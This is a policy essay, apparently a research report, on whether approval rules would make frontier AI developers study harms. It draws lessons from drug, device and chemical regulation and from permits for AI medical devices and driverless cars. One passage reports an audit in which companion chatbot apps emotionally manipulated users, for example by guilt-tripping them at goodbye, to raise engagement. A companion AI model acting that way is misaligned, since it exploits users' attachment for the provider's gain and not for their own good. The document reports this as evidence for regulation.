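A trial of three or four weeks can't show the effects of a year of companionship with a chatbot. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 active users of Character.AI, a service that offers chatbot characters, and surveyed 439 of them again about a year later. Sustained companionship predicted lower well-being, apparently because these users spent less time with other people. This evidence is weaker than a trial's. Nearly two-thirds of the users didn't take the second survey, though the researchers adjusted for this, and nobody had assigned people to use the chatbot, so some may have turned to it because their lives were already getting worse. But a developer could not have run even this weaker study before release, because it needed a year of ordinary use.

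Effects on jobs are even harder to test in advance. A developer can measure whether a model handles customers' complaints as well as a call-center worker does. Whether the worker then loses the job depends on the model's price, customers' patience, rival employers' choices and whether cheaper service creates more demand. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) similarly separates properties that researchers can assess in the model itself from effects on labor and inequality, which depend on how people deploy it. Research on AI and employment has so far relied on data from after release. Before release, a regulator could ask a developer to forecast effects on jobs and plan how to check the forecast, but not to measure them.

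Early studies also tend to miss rare harms. Suppose a chatbot triggers a mental health crisis in one of every 10,000 users. A trial with 3,000 people would have a 74% chance of including no such case. If 100 million people then used the chatbot, about 10,000 would be harmed.

### Why frontier AI fits drug-style approval poorly

Carpenter and Ezell identify several conditions that make approval regulation workable for drugs. The regulator can identify the product, which is a particular molecule, and the company responsible for it. Scientists know most of the ways a drug can go wrong, such as by damaging the liver, and can use large samples to estimate how often each one happens. The regulator can tell when a company is running a trial, and companies find it difficult to develop or sell a drug in secret.

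Frontier AI meets these conditions less well. Developers and their customers can retrain a model or connect it to other software, so the product people use may differ from the one the regulator examined. Nobody can list everything that might go wrong with a general-purpose model, and nobody can assign a probability to many of the known dangers. Testers often use red-teaming, in which they try to provoke a model into bad behavior, but they tend to look for dangers they have already imagined. Carpenter and Ezell compare this to the stress tests before the 2008 financial crisis, which did not include a severe enough fall in house prices.

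Approval regulation may still be possible. Training a frontier model takes so much computing power that a regulator might detect it, and if costs keep rising, there may be only a few companies to watch. Drug regulation took most of a century to develop, alongside better methods for clinical trials.

Their objection is strongest for catastrophic risks, which lack established warning signs. It is weaker for hiring discrimination, where the harm is well defined and Gao and colleagues could use a very large sample. But these university researchers tested models already on the market, and no license required them to do so. For harms this easy to measure, a license might mostly move the research to before release and require the developer to act on the findings.

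### Staged release and later studies

*Certified Safe* is more optimistic about approval, partly because developers build frontier models in a fairly standard sequence of steps. It proposes that a regulator authorize a model's training and, later, its deployment. The deployment approval would come with a deployment card setting legal conditions for release and listing the safety measures the developer must maintain afterwards. With such conditions, a regulator could, for example, approve a chatbot for adults only or require companion characters to stay switched off until trial results were available.

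Staged release, in which a developer releases a model to successively larger groups of users and studies each group, would partly address Gans's concern that delay postpones learning. In the mental health crisis example, a first release to 100,000 people would produce about ten cases instead of 10,000. Researchers would need to distinguish those cases from crises that would have happened anyway, and could use people still waiting for access as a comparison group.

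Staged release works much better for some harms than for others. It offers little protection against mass-casualty misuse, because one person in the first group could be enough to cause a disaster. Comparing early users with people still waiting for access could also mislead, because early users may be more skilled or enthusiastic. For effects on jobs, the comparison could fail because employers waiting for one company's model can buy a similar one from another.

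Some effects take longer to appear than any reasonable series of stages would last. A regulator can require post-market studies of these effects, but companies don't always finish the studies. Carpenter and Ezell cite research showing that five years after a group of US drug approvals, companies had fulfilled only 26 of 85 such commitments.

Regulators could also accept an early stand-in for the harm that matters. Drug regulators often do this, for instance when they approve a cancer drug because it shrinks tumors, before anyone knows whether patients live longer. For emotional dependence, a regulator might look at how a chatbot reacts when a user says goodbye. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* describes an audit of six major companion apps in which five used emotional manipulation at that moment, such as making the user feel guilty, and the tactics increased engagement.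 A developer could check for this before release at little cost.

However, a stand-in is useful only if it predicts the real harm. In the trials above, AI models that scored high on biology tests did not help novices much in the laboratory, and one openly persuasive conversation had about ten times the effect of eight weeks of covert persuasion. A regulator relying on the quicker test would have overestimated the danger in both cases. Relying on an obvious fairness test could lead a regulator to underestimate the harm.

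### What developers study now

Developers' published research already leans toward questions they can answer before release. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) covers 9,439 papers on generative AI from five large AI companies and six US universities, published between January 2020 and March 2025. Of these, 1,178 concerned safety and reliability. The companies increasingly focused on testing models and on alignment, or training a model to behave as intended. The universities did most of the research on ethics and bias.

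Only 4% of the companies' papers on generative AI dealt with high-risk settings and problems such as medicine, finance, misinformation and persuasion. Six company papers covered behavioral effects such as persuasion, and none covered addiction or how people form relationships with chatbots. The companies have probably done more research than these figures show, because Strauss and colleagues searched titles and abstracts for keywords and left out system cards and anything the companies kept private. OpenAI's trial with the MIT Media Lab began to address the lack of research on emotional dependence just as Strauss and colleagues' data ended.

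Commercial incentives can't fully explain the pattern, since the universities' share was only 6%. Strauss and colleagues also blame a lack of data, because developers have detailed records of how people use their models but outsiders see little of them. Strauss and colleagues propose giving vetted academics limited samples of these records and giving accredited auditors deeper access under confidentiality agreements. A regulator could make such access a condition of a license. People with less to lose from a bad result could then study harms that appear only once a model is in use.

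Reuel and colleagues scored 186 reports that developers published when releasing models, rating each from 0 to 3 for detail on seven subjects, including bias, privacy and environmental costs. The reports averaged 0.77, while evaluations by outsiders averaged 2.64. The comparison favors the outside evaluations, because the researchers found them by searching for studies of these subjects. The scores also measure what developers published, not what they tested. The decline over time in developers' reporting on bias and environmental costs is harder to dismiss, since some of the same companies used to report on both in detail.

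In interviews for the study, a person at a for-profit developer said of bias that "it's something we downplay" in the current political climate. The same person said evaluations are often run only if they help sell the product, affect business metrics "or if regulation forces us." This is only one of ten interviews, but it supports the claim that a license would lead to more research, at least on subjects that already have tests.

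A license could also narrow the research to those subjects. Of the seven subjects in the study, developers reported most consistently on sensitive content, such as hate speech. One interviewee thought this was partly because it is easier to define and measure than the others, and some interviewees mentioned the risk of embarrassment. A regulator would also have reason to prefer subjects that are easy to measure, because it would need clear results to justify refusing a license. US federal testing has so far covered a narrow range of risks. Political pressure could also lead a regulator to drop bias from the list, just as it may lead a company to neglect it.

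Whether a license widens the range of research therefore depends largely on what the regulator can require after the first approval. If the regulator's power ends at release, developers have a reason to study discrimination in a model's answers, some reason to run short trials, and almost no reason to follow users for a year. The regulator could keep some of that power by refusing to approve a developer's next model until the developer had finished the studies it promised for the last one. Developers replace their models often, so the deadline would usually come soon. The findings would often concern a model the developer had already replaced, but the regulator could still use them to decide which harms to test for in the new one.

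## Did approval rules make drug, device and chemical makers do more research?

US drug companies have needed some form of permission to sell new drugs since 1938, and makers of the riskiest medical devices have needed it since 1976. Chemicals allow a comparison, because for decades the United States let companies sell new substances without testing them, while Europe required tests. A rule can do well on one measure and badly on another, so three questions need separate answers for each industry: whether companies did more research, whether the research changed or stopped any products, and how many useful products the rule prevented.

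### How drug trials became routine

In 1937 a Tennessee company dissolved an antibacterial drug in a poisonous solvent and sold the mixture as a syrup. More than 100 people died. The company had not tested the syrup for toxicity, and no law required it to. Congress responded in 1938 with a law requiring companies to send the FDA evidence that a new drug was safe before selling it. If the FDA raised no objection within about two months, the company could sell the drug. It did not have to show that the drug worked.

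Congress went further in 1962, after the sedative thalidomide caused severe birth defects in thousands of children, most of them outside the United States. It required companies to provide "substantial evidence" from well-controlled studies that a drug was effective. Such studies compare patients who take the drug with similar patients who don't. Congress also made companies wait for the FDA's approval before selling a drug, and gave the agency more power over trials on people.

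The FDA then applied the new standard to drugs introduced between 1938 and 1962. By 1984 it had found about 1,050 of some 3,400 products ineffective, often because no adequate trial supported them. Companies had sent the FDA the safety evidence that the law required, but had sold hundreds of drugs without good evidence of benefit. They did this even though they had a commercial reason to find out whether their drugs worked, since doctors and patients care about that.

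The 1962 law was only partly responsible for controlled trials. British researchers had run a well-known randomized trial of a tuberculosis drug in the 1940s. Carpenter and Ezell add that cancer researchers, especially at the National Cancer Institute, shaped the FDA's system of testing in phases. Scientists invented the method, and the FDA made it hard for companies to skip because it could refuse approval.

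Since the 1990s the FDA has often accepted less evidence, and companies have supplied less. The Kaiser Permanente Institute for Health Policy (2022), working with researchers at Harvard, compared drugs the FDA approved in 1995–1997 with those approved in 2015–2017. The share of approvals that rested on at least two main trials fell from 81% to 53%. The share of trials that randomly assigned patients to treatments fell from 94% to 82%, and the share that compared the new drug with an existing treatment fell from 44% to 29%.

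There are good reasons for some of this. More new drugs treat rare diseases, for which companies can't recruit many patients, and about three-quarters of recent new drugs have qualified for faster review. But the pattern is what we would expect if companies run about as many trials as they need for approval.

### The drugs that never reached the market

The best-known estimate of how much the 1962 law reduced the number of new drugs comes from the economist Sam Peltzman's *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973). Peltzman measured how the number of new drugs introduced each year before the law had varied with the size of the drug market, and used that relationship to predict about 40 new drugs a year afterward. Companies introduced about 16 a year between 1963 and 1970, and he attributed the whole difference to the law. He also argued that patients had wasted little money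 on ineffective drugs before the law, so they lost more from the missing drugs than they gained from the new evidence.

Critics objected that the number of new drugs had begun to fall before 1962. A forecast based on market size doesn't account for whether scientists are running out of easy discoveries, or whether the thalidomide disaster would have made companies more cautious without a new law. Counting drugs also gives a minor variation on an existing medicine the same weight as the first treatment for a disease.

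The economists Henry Grabowski, John Vernon and Lacy Glenn Thomas tried to separate the law's effect from these trends by comparing the United States with Britain, which regulated drugs less strictly at the time. In *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation* (1978), they reported that the number of new drugs per dollar of research fell about sixfold in the United States during the 1960s and about threefold in Britain. If American companies would otherwise have seen the same decline as British ones, stricter regulation cut the number of new drugs per research dollar by about half, which is a large effect but smaller than the one Peltzman estimated.

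Neither estimate measures whether companies did less research on harm. A company that runs five trials on one drug does more testing than a company that runs one trial on each of three drugs, but it launches fewer drugs. Some of the missing drugs would also have proved useless or dangerous in a proper trial. A simple count of new drugs treats abandoning them as a loss, even though the law was intended to have that effect.

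### Studies after approval

Once a drug is on sale, its maker has less to gain from further research. *Development times, clinical testing, postmarket follow-up, and safety risks* (Moore and Furberg, 2014) reports that by 2013 companies had fulfilled only 26 of 85 post-market commitments for drugs approved in 2008.

The FDA now calls studies that the law obliges a company to do "requirements" and studies that the company only agrees to do "commitments". Most studies used to be commitments, and the trade magazine MM+M (2008) reported that companies had never started 71% of the outstanding ones. A 2007 law let the FDA order more studies of safety problems.

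More recent figures vary with what people count. The FDA's *Report on the Performance of Drugs and Biologics Firms* gives figures for September 2024, and RAPS's *FDA report offers complicated picture of industry* gives comparable figures from ten years earlier. Al-Faruque's *Study* (2026) describes a more favorable count that Maximilian Siebert and colleagues published in July 2026.

| Studies counted | Date of the count | Result |
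|---|---|---|
| Commitments for drugs approved in 2008 (Moore and Furberg) | 2013 | 31% of 85 fulfilled |
| Requirements set in fiscal 2008 (RAPS) | September 2014 | 45% of 128 fulfilled, 22% released |
| Requirements set in fiscal 2018 (FDA) | September 2024 | 35% of 316 fulfilled, 20% released, 24% delayed |
| Commitments set in fiscal 2018 (FDA) | September 2024 | 69% of 100 fulfilled, 13% released |
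| Safety and efficacy trials for 59 drugs approved in 2016–2023 (Al-Faruque) | End of 2023 | 86% of 88 completed |

"Released" means the FDA excused the company from the study, usually because the study had become impractical or pointless or the drug had left the market. After about six years, companies had fulfilled 57% of the 2008 requirements and 44% of the 2018 ones, excluding released studies. These figures show no improvement, though the mix of studies may have changed.

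The 86% figure covers a narrower group, because only 59 of the 370 drugs that Siebert and colleagues examined had the kind of trial they counted. A company can also complete a trial before the FDA accepts its report.

Companies fulfill a larger share of the studies they agree to do than of those the law requires, probably because they agree to studies they expect to finish, while some of the required ones are hard to carry out. Just over half of the requirements behind schedule in 2024 were studies in children.

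The FDA also rarely punishes delay. According to the Kaiser Permanente Institute for Health Policy, the agency can fine companies for late or missing studies but had never done so by 2022. For drugs approved in 2013–2016, about three-quarters of the studies that companies finished or expected to finish by 2020 were late. However, the late studies that companies did finish were typically delayed by only about six months.

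European regulators also have trouble getting companies to finish required research on time. *Approval of Cancer Drugs With Uncertain Therapeutic Value* examined cancer drugs that regulators had approved while ordering further clinical research. It found that after about seven years, companies had met all their obligations for half of the European approvals, and on time for only one approval.

Over half of these studies, once finished, gave doctors new information or led the regulator to act, according to *New Drug Postmarketing Requirements and Commitments in the US* (2022), a review of 27 journal articles and 34 government reports. Some led the FDA to withdraw an approval. *Navigating the Prescription Drug Information System* gives the example of Avastin, which the FDA approved for advanced breast cancer in 2008 because it slowed tumor growth. A later trial did not show that patients lived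 longer, and the FDA withdrew that approval in 2011. Makena, a drug meant to prevent premature birth, had been on the market for twelve years when it lost its approval in 2023, after a trial found no meaningful benefit.

Drug companies also run many studies that nobody orders. *Analysis of Postapproval Clinical Trials of Therapeutics* (Skydel, Luxkaranayagam and colleagues, 2019) examined 37 drugs for which the FDA had asked for no new clinical studies and found 600 company trials. Of these, 363 (60.5%) tested the drug against diseases it was not yet approved to treat, where a good result could open a new market. Only 72 (12%) dealt solely with the approved use, and 14 of the drugs had no such trial.

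Skydel and colleagues classified only 20 of the 600 trials by a safety outcome, though many of the others probably recorded side effects too. The FDA may have asked for no studies because it saw few open questions about these drugs, in which case companies had less to investigate. Even so, when the FDA didn't order studies, the companies mostly did research that could increase their sales.

### Devices that moved to lighter review

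US law sorts medical devices into three classes. The maker of a Class I device generally only has to register with the FDA. The maker of a Class II device usually has to show that it is much like one already on sale. The maker of a Class III device needs FDA approval, which generally requires evidence from clinical trials. In one survey of mostly young companies, the average cost was $75 million for Class III and $24 million for Class II.

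*Regulating the Innovators* (Parker Rogers, 2025) estimates the effects of strict review by studying types of device that the FDA moved to a lower class. Twelve types, including soft contact lenses, moved from Class III to Class II, and 56 lower-risk types moved from Class II to Class I. For each type, Rogers measured how patents, new companies and reports of injuries changed after the move, then subtracted the change for similar devices that stayed in the same class. Companies found the moves hard to predict, and the two groups had followed similar trends beforehand, so he attributes the remaining difference to the lighter rules.

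Moving device types from Class III to Class II increased patents and new device submissions by between 140% and more than 300%, depending on the comparison group. The number of companies submitting a device for the first time rose sevenfold, though from only one per device type every ten years. Companies with the least FDA experience increased their submissions by about 850%, compared with about 50% for the most experienced.

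Submissions jumped immediately, while patents rose slowly. Rogers suggests that companies had finished products waiting, including some that they already sold in Europe. Under strict review, the companies had apparently kept those products out of the US market rather than run trials, as Henry and Ottaviani's model predicts when the standard is too expensive to meet.

Rogers found no consistent change in serious injuries after these moves, although his preferred comparison suggests that hospitalizations may have increased. Surprisingly, after devices moved from Class II to Class I, yearly hospitalizations fell by 61% to 71% relative to comparable devices, and a device type's chance of having at least one patent that mentioned safety in a given year roughly doubled.

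Rogers's main explanation is liability. In the 1990s, companies that had followed the FDA's Class II rules could often use this as a defense when injured patients sued. A company whose device moved to Class I lost that defense and had more reason to prevent injuries. The improvement was greater among large companies, which can't escape a big judgment as easily by going bankrupt. When the FDA moved another group of devices to Class I in 2015, their makers already faced lawsuits, and he found no improvement in safety.

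Matthew Fiedler, an economist at the Brookings Institution, was less convinced by the injury figures. In *Comments on “Regulating the Innovators”*, a response to an earlier version of the paper, he called the results for Class III devices mixed and somewhat noisy. He also noted that during the study period the FDA's injury database began to include reports from hospitals and other providers in 1991, from distributors and volunteers in 1993, and from manufacturers in 1996, around the time many devices moved to Class I. Low counts from the early years may therefore be a poor guide to what would have happened later.

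The comparison devices went through the same changes, so this is a problem only if the new reporting rules affected the two groups differently. Rogers responds that the 2015 moves produced no drop in reported injuries, so lighter regulation doesn't seem to make companies report less. That doesn't fully answer Fiedler's objection, because if the earlier drop came from changes to the database in the 1990s, we would also expect no drop in 2015.

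Fiedler accepted that classification has big effects on patents and on new companies, but he doubted that the effects would be the same for other Class III devices. The FDA chose these 12 types because it thought lighter rules could keep them safe. They were also established products, so the study provides little evidence about a new kind of device whose dangers nobody understands yet.

Rogers's patent data also don't show whether companies did less research on harm. Patents measure invention, and the study's only measure of safety research is whether patents mention safety. Companies whose devices left Class III may have invented more while running fewer clinical trials.

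Matthew Grennan and Robert Town estimated the value of the trials that US regulators required for stents, small tubes that hold open the arteries of the heart. Their paper, *Regulating Innovation with Uncertain Quality*, compares the United States with the European Union, which let companies sell new devices with much less evidence. Town told Knowledge at Wharton that they tracked how the market shares of stents sold in both places changed over time, and compared them with those of stents sold only in Europe. From this they inferred how much doctors had learned from the US trials, and weighed the value of that information for patients against the harm from waiting longer and having fewer stents to choose from.

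They concluded that US requirements for these stents were close to ideal, and that European patients would have been better off with stricter ones. Town said they were surprised, because they had expected the FDA to be too strict. They also found that better information from devices already in use would be very valuable, partly because regulators could then require less testing before release.

Rogers and the stent researchers, Grennan and Town, can both be right. Trials may be worth their cost for a device that goes inside the heart, but not for a type of contact lens that people have worn for twenty years. Grennan and Town didn't establish how many trials the companies would have run voluntarily, which Town named as the next question they wanted to study.

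### Chemicals with and without required tests

Unlike drugs and devices, chemicals resemble AI in that much of their harm falls on people other than the buyer, such as workers, neighbors and people who drink the water downstream.

The US Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 required a company to notify the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) at least 90 days before making a new chemical. The company had to hand over any test results it already had, but it didn't have to run tests. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, reported in *Chemical Regulation* (2005) that most notices contained no test data and only about 15% contained data on health or safety. The campaign group EDF reports that more than 95% of notices had no data on harm to wildlife and ecosystems. Tests could take over a year and cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, and the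 law gave companies no reason to pay for them.

The EPA filled the gap by predicting a chemical's toxicity from tests on similar molecules. Agency officials told GAO that their models were useful for screening and more likely to raise a false alarm than to miss a danger. The models' accuracy varied by property. In a 2001 study by a chemical company, they very accurately predicted how toxic certain plastics and similar materials were to rainbow trout, but were wrong about the effect on algae in about a quarter of cases.

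Some of the best evidence that companies produce data when regulators require it comes from another check on the models. In 1993 the EPA and European officials compared the agency's predictions with test results that companies had submitted in Europe, where the law had required a basic set of tests for new chemicals since the early 1980s. The United States required only notice of a new chemical, so the EPA mostly had to guess what such tests would show.

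The 1976 law did let the EPA order tests, but the agency first had to show that existing data were insufficient. It also had to show either that a chemical might pose an unreasonable risk, or that companies made a lot of it and people or the environment might be heavily exposed. The EPA therefore often needed some evidence of danger before it could order tests. By 2005 it had ordered tests for fewer than 200 of the roughly 62,000 chemicals that were on the market when its reviews began. According to GAO's *Toxic Substances* (1991), the EPA had received results for only 22 chemicals in the law's first 15 years and had assessed 13 of them.

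Voluntary testing did better for a time. In 1998 the EPA, industry and environmental groups set up a program under which companies agreed to provide basic data on about 2,800 widely used chemicals, though nobody volunteered to test another 300 on the original list. Even with the new data, the EPA could still restrict a chemical only after proving that it posed an unreasonable risk.

In 2016, Congress reformed the law and strengthened the EPA's power to refuse permission for new chemicals. The agency must now formally decide what risk each new chemical poses before a company can manufacture it, and it can order tests more easily. But the law still does not require companies to submit a standard set of tests with each notice, so the EPA may not receive the evidence it needs to refuse permission. GAO found that the agency typically met the 90-day limit for these decisions less than 10% of the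 time.

The European Union took a different approach in its 2007 chemicals law, REACH, whose motto is "no data, no market." A company that makes or imports more than a ton of a substance each year has to register it and provide safety data, with more tests required at higher volumes. GAO's *Chemical Regulation* (2007) stresses that this applies to old chemicals as well as new ones, and that companies have to ensure their chemicals are safe, whereas US regulators generally had to prove danger. Companies also need specific permission to keep using the most worrying substances.

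Including old chemicals corrected a flaw in Europe's earlier law, which had required tests only for new substances. The European Commission concluded in 2001 that the earlier law had discouraged companies from inventing new chemicals, because they could keep selling old ones without testing them. An approval rule that covers only new products can therefore protect older, more dangerous ones from competition.

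By the last main deadline, in 2018, companies had registered more than 20,000 substances under REACH, but many of the registration files were poor. Germany's Federal Institute for Risk Assessment reported in 2015 that more than half of the files it screened for high-volume chemicals failed at least one data requirement. In 2018 the European Chemicals Agency found important safety information missing from about three-quarters of the files it checked in detail, though it often chose files because it suspected gaps.

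Some companies had argued that a test was unnecessary because a similar chemical was safe. REACH permits such arguments, partly to limit experiments on animals, but officials often found them weak. Despite the law's principle of "no data, no market", companies could often sell a chemical while its file had gaps, because regulators did not have to judge the quality of the evidence before registration. The law still probably produced far more data than its US counterpart.

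### What carries over to AI

The history of chemical regulation suggests that requiring AI developers to notify a regulator is unlikely to produce new research. Letting the regulator order tests would help only if it didn't first have to prove that a model was dangerous. The rules would also have to specify which harms to test for, since drug companies required to study safety often neglected effectiveness.

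REACH and the FDA's follow-up studies also show that whether companies do the required research depends heavily on enforcement. If AI developers could release a model as soon as they filed a report, they might fill the report with weak arguments that the model was similar to an earlier, safe one. A regulator would need enough experts to read the reports before release and the authority to reject them.

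Slow tests are less useful for AI models than for chemicals. A chemical remains the same molecule for as long as anyone sells it. If it stays on the market for thirty years, a one-year toxicity test takes up little of that time, and every company that makes the chemical can use the result. An AI developer may replace its model within a year, and the next one may behave differently.

Exempting products already on sale is less serious for AI than for chemicals, because companies tend to retire old AI models, while chemicals that went untested in 1979 could remain in use for decades. Publicly downloadable models are an exception, because people can keep using their copies after the developer has retired them.

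Drug regulators could also demand controlled trials because scientists already knew how to run them. An AI regulator could likewise demand tests for hiring discrimination, but no one has yet developed a comparable way to test for job losses. Requiring such tests anyway might encourage people to develop better methods, but the first applications would contain little useful evidence.

Rogers's results on new companies are a serious warning about the drawbacks of licensing AI, but he also found that lighter review was riskier for younger types of device. He estimated that moving a device type from Class III to Class II would make reported injuries more severe if the type was less than about 30 years old, and less severe if it was older. For moves from Class II to Class I, the dividing age was about 63 years. These ages are rough because they come from fitting straight lines to scattered results,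 and AI may mature much faster than medical devices. Still, they give little support for light review of a technology whose dangers researchers are just beginning to discover.

His findings on lawsuits are more useful for drafting an AI license. Developers may ask for protection from lawsuits in return for submitting to review, on the grounds that a regulator has already judged their model safe. If Rogers is right about the 1990s, that protection could weaken their incentive to look for harms the regulator missed.

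## What do developers test where AI already needs approval?

Some AI products already need official permission. The FDA reviews medical devices that use AI, California issues permits for driverless cars, and Chinese officials test chatbots before companies can offer them to the public. These requirements are closer to an AI license than the rules for drugs or chemicals are, and they show what developers submit when a government can refuse approval.

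In March 2024 India's technology ministry tried a broader rule, telling companies to get permission before offering untested or unreliable AI models to Indian users. The ministry dropped the requirement two weeks later, after industry complaints, so nobody can tell whether it would have changed companies' research.

### Medical devices that use AI

By September 2026 the FDA's list of authorized AI devices had 1,614 entries, according to The Medical Futurist's *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices*. The true number is probably higher, because the FDA cautions that the list is incomplete, according to IntuitionLabs. About three-quarters of the listed devices are for radiology, including software that checks brain scans for bleeding.

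Most AI medical devices reach the market through 510(k), the FDA's lighter review based on similarity to an earlier device. The maker of a new brain-scan program might compare it with an older one, then test it on stored scans that doctors have already diagnosed. The company doesn't have to try the program on patients. If no similar device exists, the company can use the De Novo route, where it must show without such a comparison that its device is safe and effective. Later companies can then compare their own devices with that one.

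Windecker, Baj and colleagues examined the public records of all 903 devices on the list in August 2024 (*Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use*, 2025). Companies had used 510(k) for 877 (97%), De Novo for 22 and full approval for two. The records therefore mostly show what companies do when a regulator can refuse permission but doesn't require testing with patients.

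Many companies did some clinical research anyway. According to the records, 505 devices (56%) had a clinical study and 218 (24%) did not. The records for the rest don't include this information. The FDA may have asked for some of the studies, and hospitals may have wanted others before buying, so we can't tell how many the companies would have done without review.

Only 12 of the 505 studies were randomized trials, and another 41 followed patients forward in time without randomizing them. At least 193 used existing records, and the public documents didn't describe the design of the remaining 259. Even fewer devices have evidence that they improve patients' health, according to *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*. A program can find more tumors without helping anyone, for instance if doctors ignore its warnings or the extra tumors would never have made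 the patients ill.

The records also contain little evidence about discrimination, although a program trained mainly on one group of patients may work less well on others. Of the 505 clinical studies, 29% gave information by sex and 23% by age. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* found that, for 168 devices from 2024, 44% of the public summaries reported the patients' sex and 15% their race or ethnicity. A breakdown of the patients doesn't show whether the device worked equally well for each group. *The current state of demographic subgroup reporting for commercially available AI*, a 2026 review of radiology products, found 545 performance studies, of which only 77 (14%) gave both the number of patients in a group and the results for that group.

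Companies may have sent the FDA more than it published. But a hospital usually can't tell from the public record whether a device works for its own patients.

Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025) found in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* that companies had recalled 60 of 950 devices, some of them several times, for a total of 182 recalls. The odds of a recall were 2.8 times as high (plausible range 1.6 to 4.7) for devices with no reported clinical testing, as we would expect if skipping clinical research let bad devices through. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of clearance, roughly double the share for all 510(k) devices.

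A later study, *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), makes the link between clinical studies and fewer recalls look weaker. It used the same 903 devices as Windecker and colleagues. Companies had recalled 7.8% of the devices without a clinical study and 2.6% of those with one, but most of the gap disappeared when the researchers adjusted for other differences. For a typical radiology product that combined software with hardware, they estimated a 4.9% chance of recall within a year if it had no clinical study and 3.7% if it had one. The plausible ranges, 1.6% to 16.8% and 1.2% to 12.7%, overlap almost completely.

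Hardware may explain part of the difference between the two results. Companies recalled 12.1% of products that combined software with a physical device, but only 2.1% of those that were software alone. Ren and colleagues adjusted for whether a product included hardware, but Lee and colleagues did not. If products with hardware are also less likely to have clinical studies, some of the recalls that Lee and colleagues linked to missing studies may have been due to hardware faults.

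Recalls are also an imperfect measure of harm. Publicly traded companies made 53% of the devices that Lee and colleagues studied but accounted for 92% of the recalls. Lee and colleagues suggest investors may push these companies to launch too soon. Or the companies' devices may be in more hospitals, where more people can notice faults. A faulty device may never be recalled if few people use it or nobody monitors it.

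Ren and colleagues found that the most common problem among recalled devices, affecting 12 of the 43, concerned how people used them. Testing a program on stored scans would miss many such problems because no doctor is using it on a real patient. Lee and colleagues propose either requiring studies that follow patients or granting temporary clearances that would expire unless the company supplied more evidence. A temporary clearance would give the company a reason to keep studying its device after release, which ordinary clearance mostly doesn't do.

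AI software also changes more often than most medical devices. The FDA can approve a company's plan for updating and retesting its product, so the company doesn't have to apply again for each planned change. Only 28 of the 168 devices from 2024 had such a plan. The developer of a frontier model would need one even more, since it may alter the model every few weeks.

But the FDA has little experience with frontier models. The Medical Futurist reports that by September 2026 the agency had not authorized any device that used generative AI or a large language model. Many people ask general chatbots about their symptoms, but a developer can usually stay outside the FDA's rules by not marketing its chatbot for diagnosis or treatment. A license that covered only particular uses of AI would leave a similar gap.

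### Driverless cars in California

In California a company needs one permit to test self-driving cars with a human at the wheel, another to test them with nobody at the wheel, and a third to offer them to the public. The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues all three, and the state's Public Utilities Commission decides whether the company may charge passengers. Each stage lets the company collect evidence for its next application.

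When Cruise and Waymo began carrying passengers without drivers, the DMV's rules required a company to report any collision during testing within ten days. Once a year, it also had to report how often its software had failed or a human driver had taken over. Before it could serve the public, it had to describe its test methods, the miles its cars had driven and their collisions. The DMV set no maximum crash rate, so the company had to certify that it was satisfied, based on its own tests, that the cars were safe.

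These rules produced a lot of data, but some of it was hard to interpret. A company could reduce the number of human takeovers by testing on easier roads, without improving its software. Tutt's proposed standard for fatal accidents would have been much more informative, but it would require roughly 265 million miles of driving. Waymo's driverless cars didn't pass that total until 2026, after carrying passengers for years.

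The DMV also relied on companies to tell it about accidents. On October 2, 2023, a car hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The Cruise car braked but ran over her and stopped. It then tried to pull over with her still underneath, dragging her about 20 feet at up to 7 mph, according to the DMV's account in a California Public Utilities Commission document.

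Cruise staff met DMV officials and the highway patrol the next day and showed them a video. VentureBeat reported, citing the DMV's order, that the video ended when the car first stopped, so the officials did not see the car drag her. The DMV later learned about the dragging from another agency. Cruise insisted that it had shown the full video. A law firm hired by Cruise concluded that its staff had tried to play the whole recording but had connection problems, and had not told the officials what happened after the first stop. Even on that account, Cruise did not tell its regulator the most important fact it knew about the accident.

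On October 24 the DMV suspended Cruise's permits for public service and driverless testing. According to the California DMV's *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023), the department can do this immediately when it finds an unreasonable risk to the public, and a suspension has no set length. Fortune (2023) reported that within days Cruise had grounded its entire fleet, including its cars in other states. General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxi service in December 2024.

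The suspension supports Carpenter and Ezell's point that a company has a lot to lose if its regulator stops trusting it. Despite that risk, Cruise did not fully explain the accident the day after it happened. An AI developer could leave out a bad test result much more easily than Cruise could hide a collision on a public street.

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, publishes far more safety research than California's permits require. In its latest analysis, which covers more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026, Waymo found that its cars were in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026).

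Permits probably don't explain much of this research. In 2020 Waymo published a study of collisions over 6.1 million miles of driving around Phoenix, Arizona, where companies could run driverless cars without a review like California's. Waymo had other reasons to publish, since it needed to persuade passengers to ride in a car with no driver and wanted cities and states to let it expand. Since 2021 federal regulators have required companies to report crashes involving automated cars, which gives Waymo and outside researchers a common set of records.

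Self-driving car companies have an unusually strong commercial reason to study safety. Their passengers are among the people a crash would hurt, so a company that can prove its cars are safer can advertise that. Most chatbot users gain nothing from a study showing that the chatbot doesn't weaken democracy or lower other people's wages, so Waymo's record isn't evidence that AI developers would voluntarily study those harms.

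Waymo also had a favorable result to report. Cruise had published flattering comparisons with human drivers earlier in 2023, so a company that publishes average crash rates won't necessarily be as open about a bad accident.

An average can also hide a specific weakness, as Waymo's freeway problems showed. On November 11, 2026, the DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from California freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety." Paoletto (2026) describes the two incidents behind the decision in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*. Three cars entered a stretch of Highway 101 closed for construction, and another car tried to pass highway patrol vehicles holding back traffic on Highway 280. The DMV said that Waymo's cars had kept driving into construction zones despite earlier corrections and restrictions. Waymo replied that the incidents near the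 construction site had caused no collisions or injuries.

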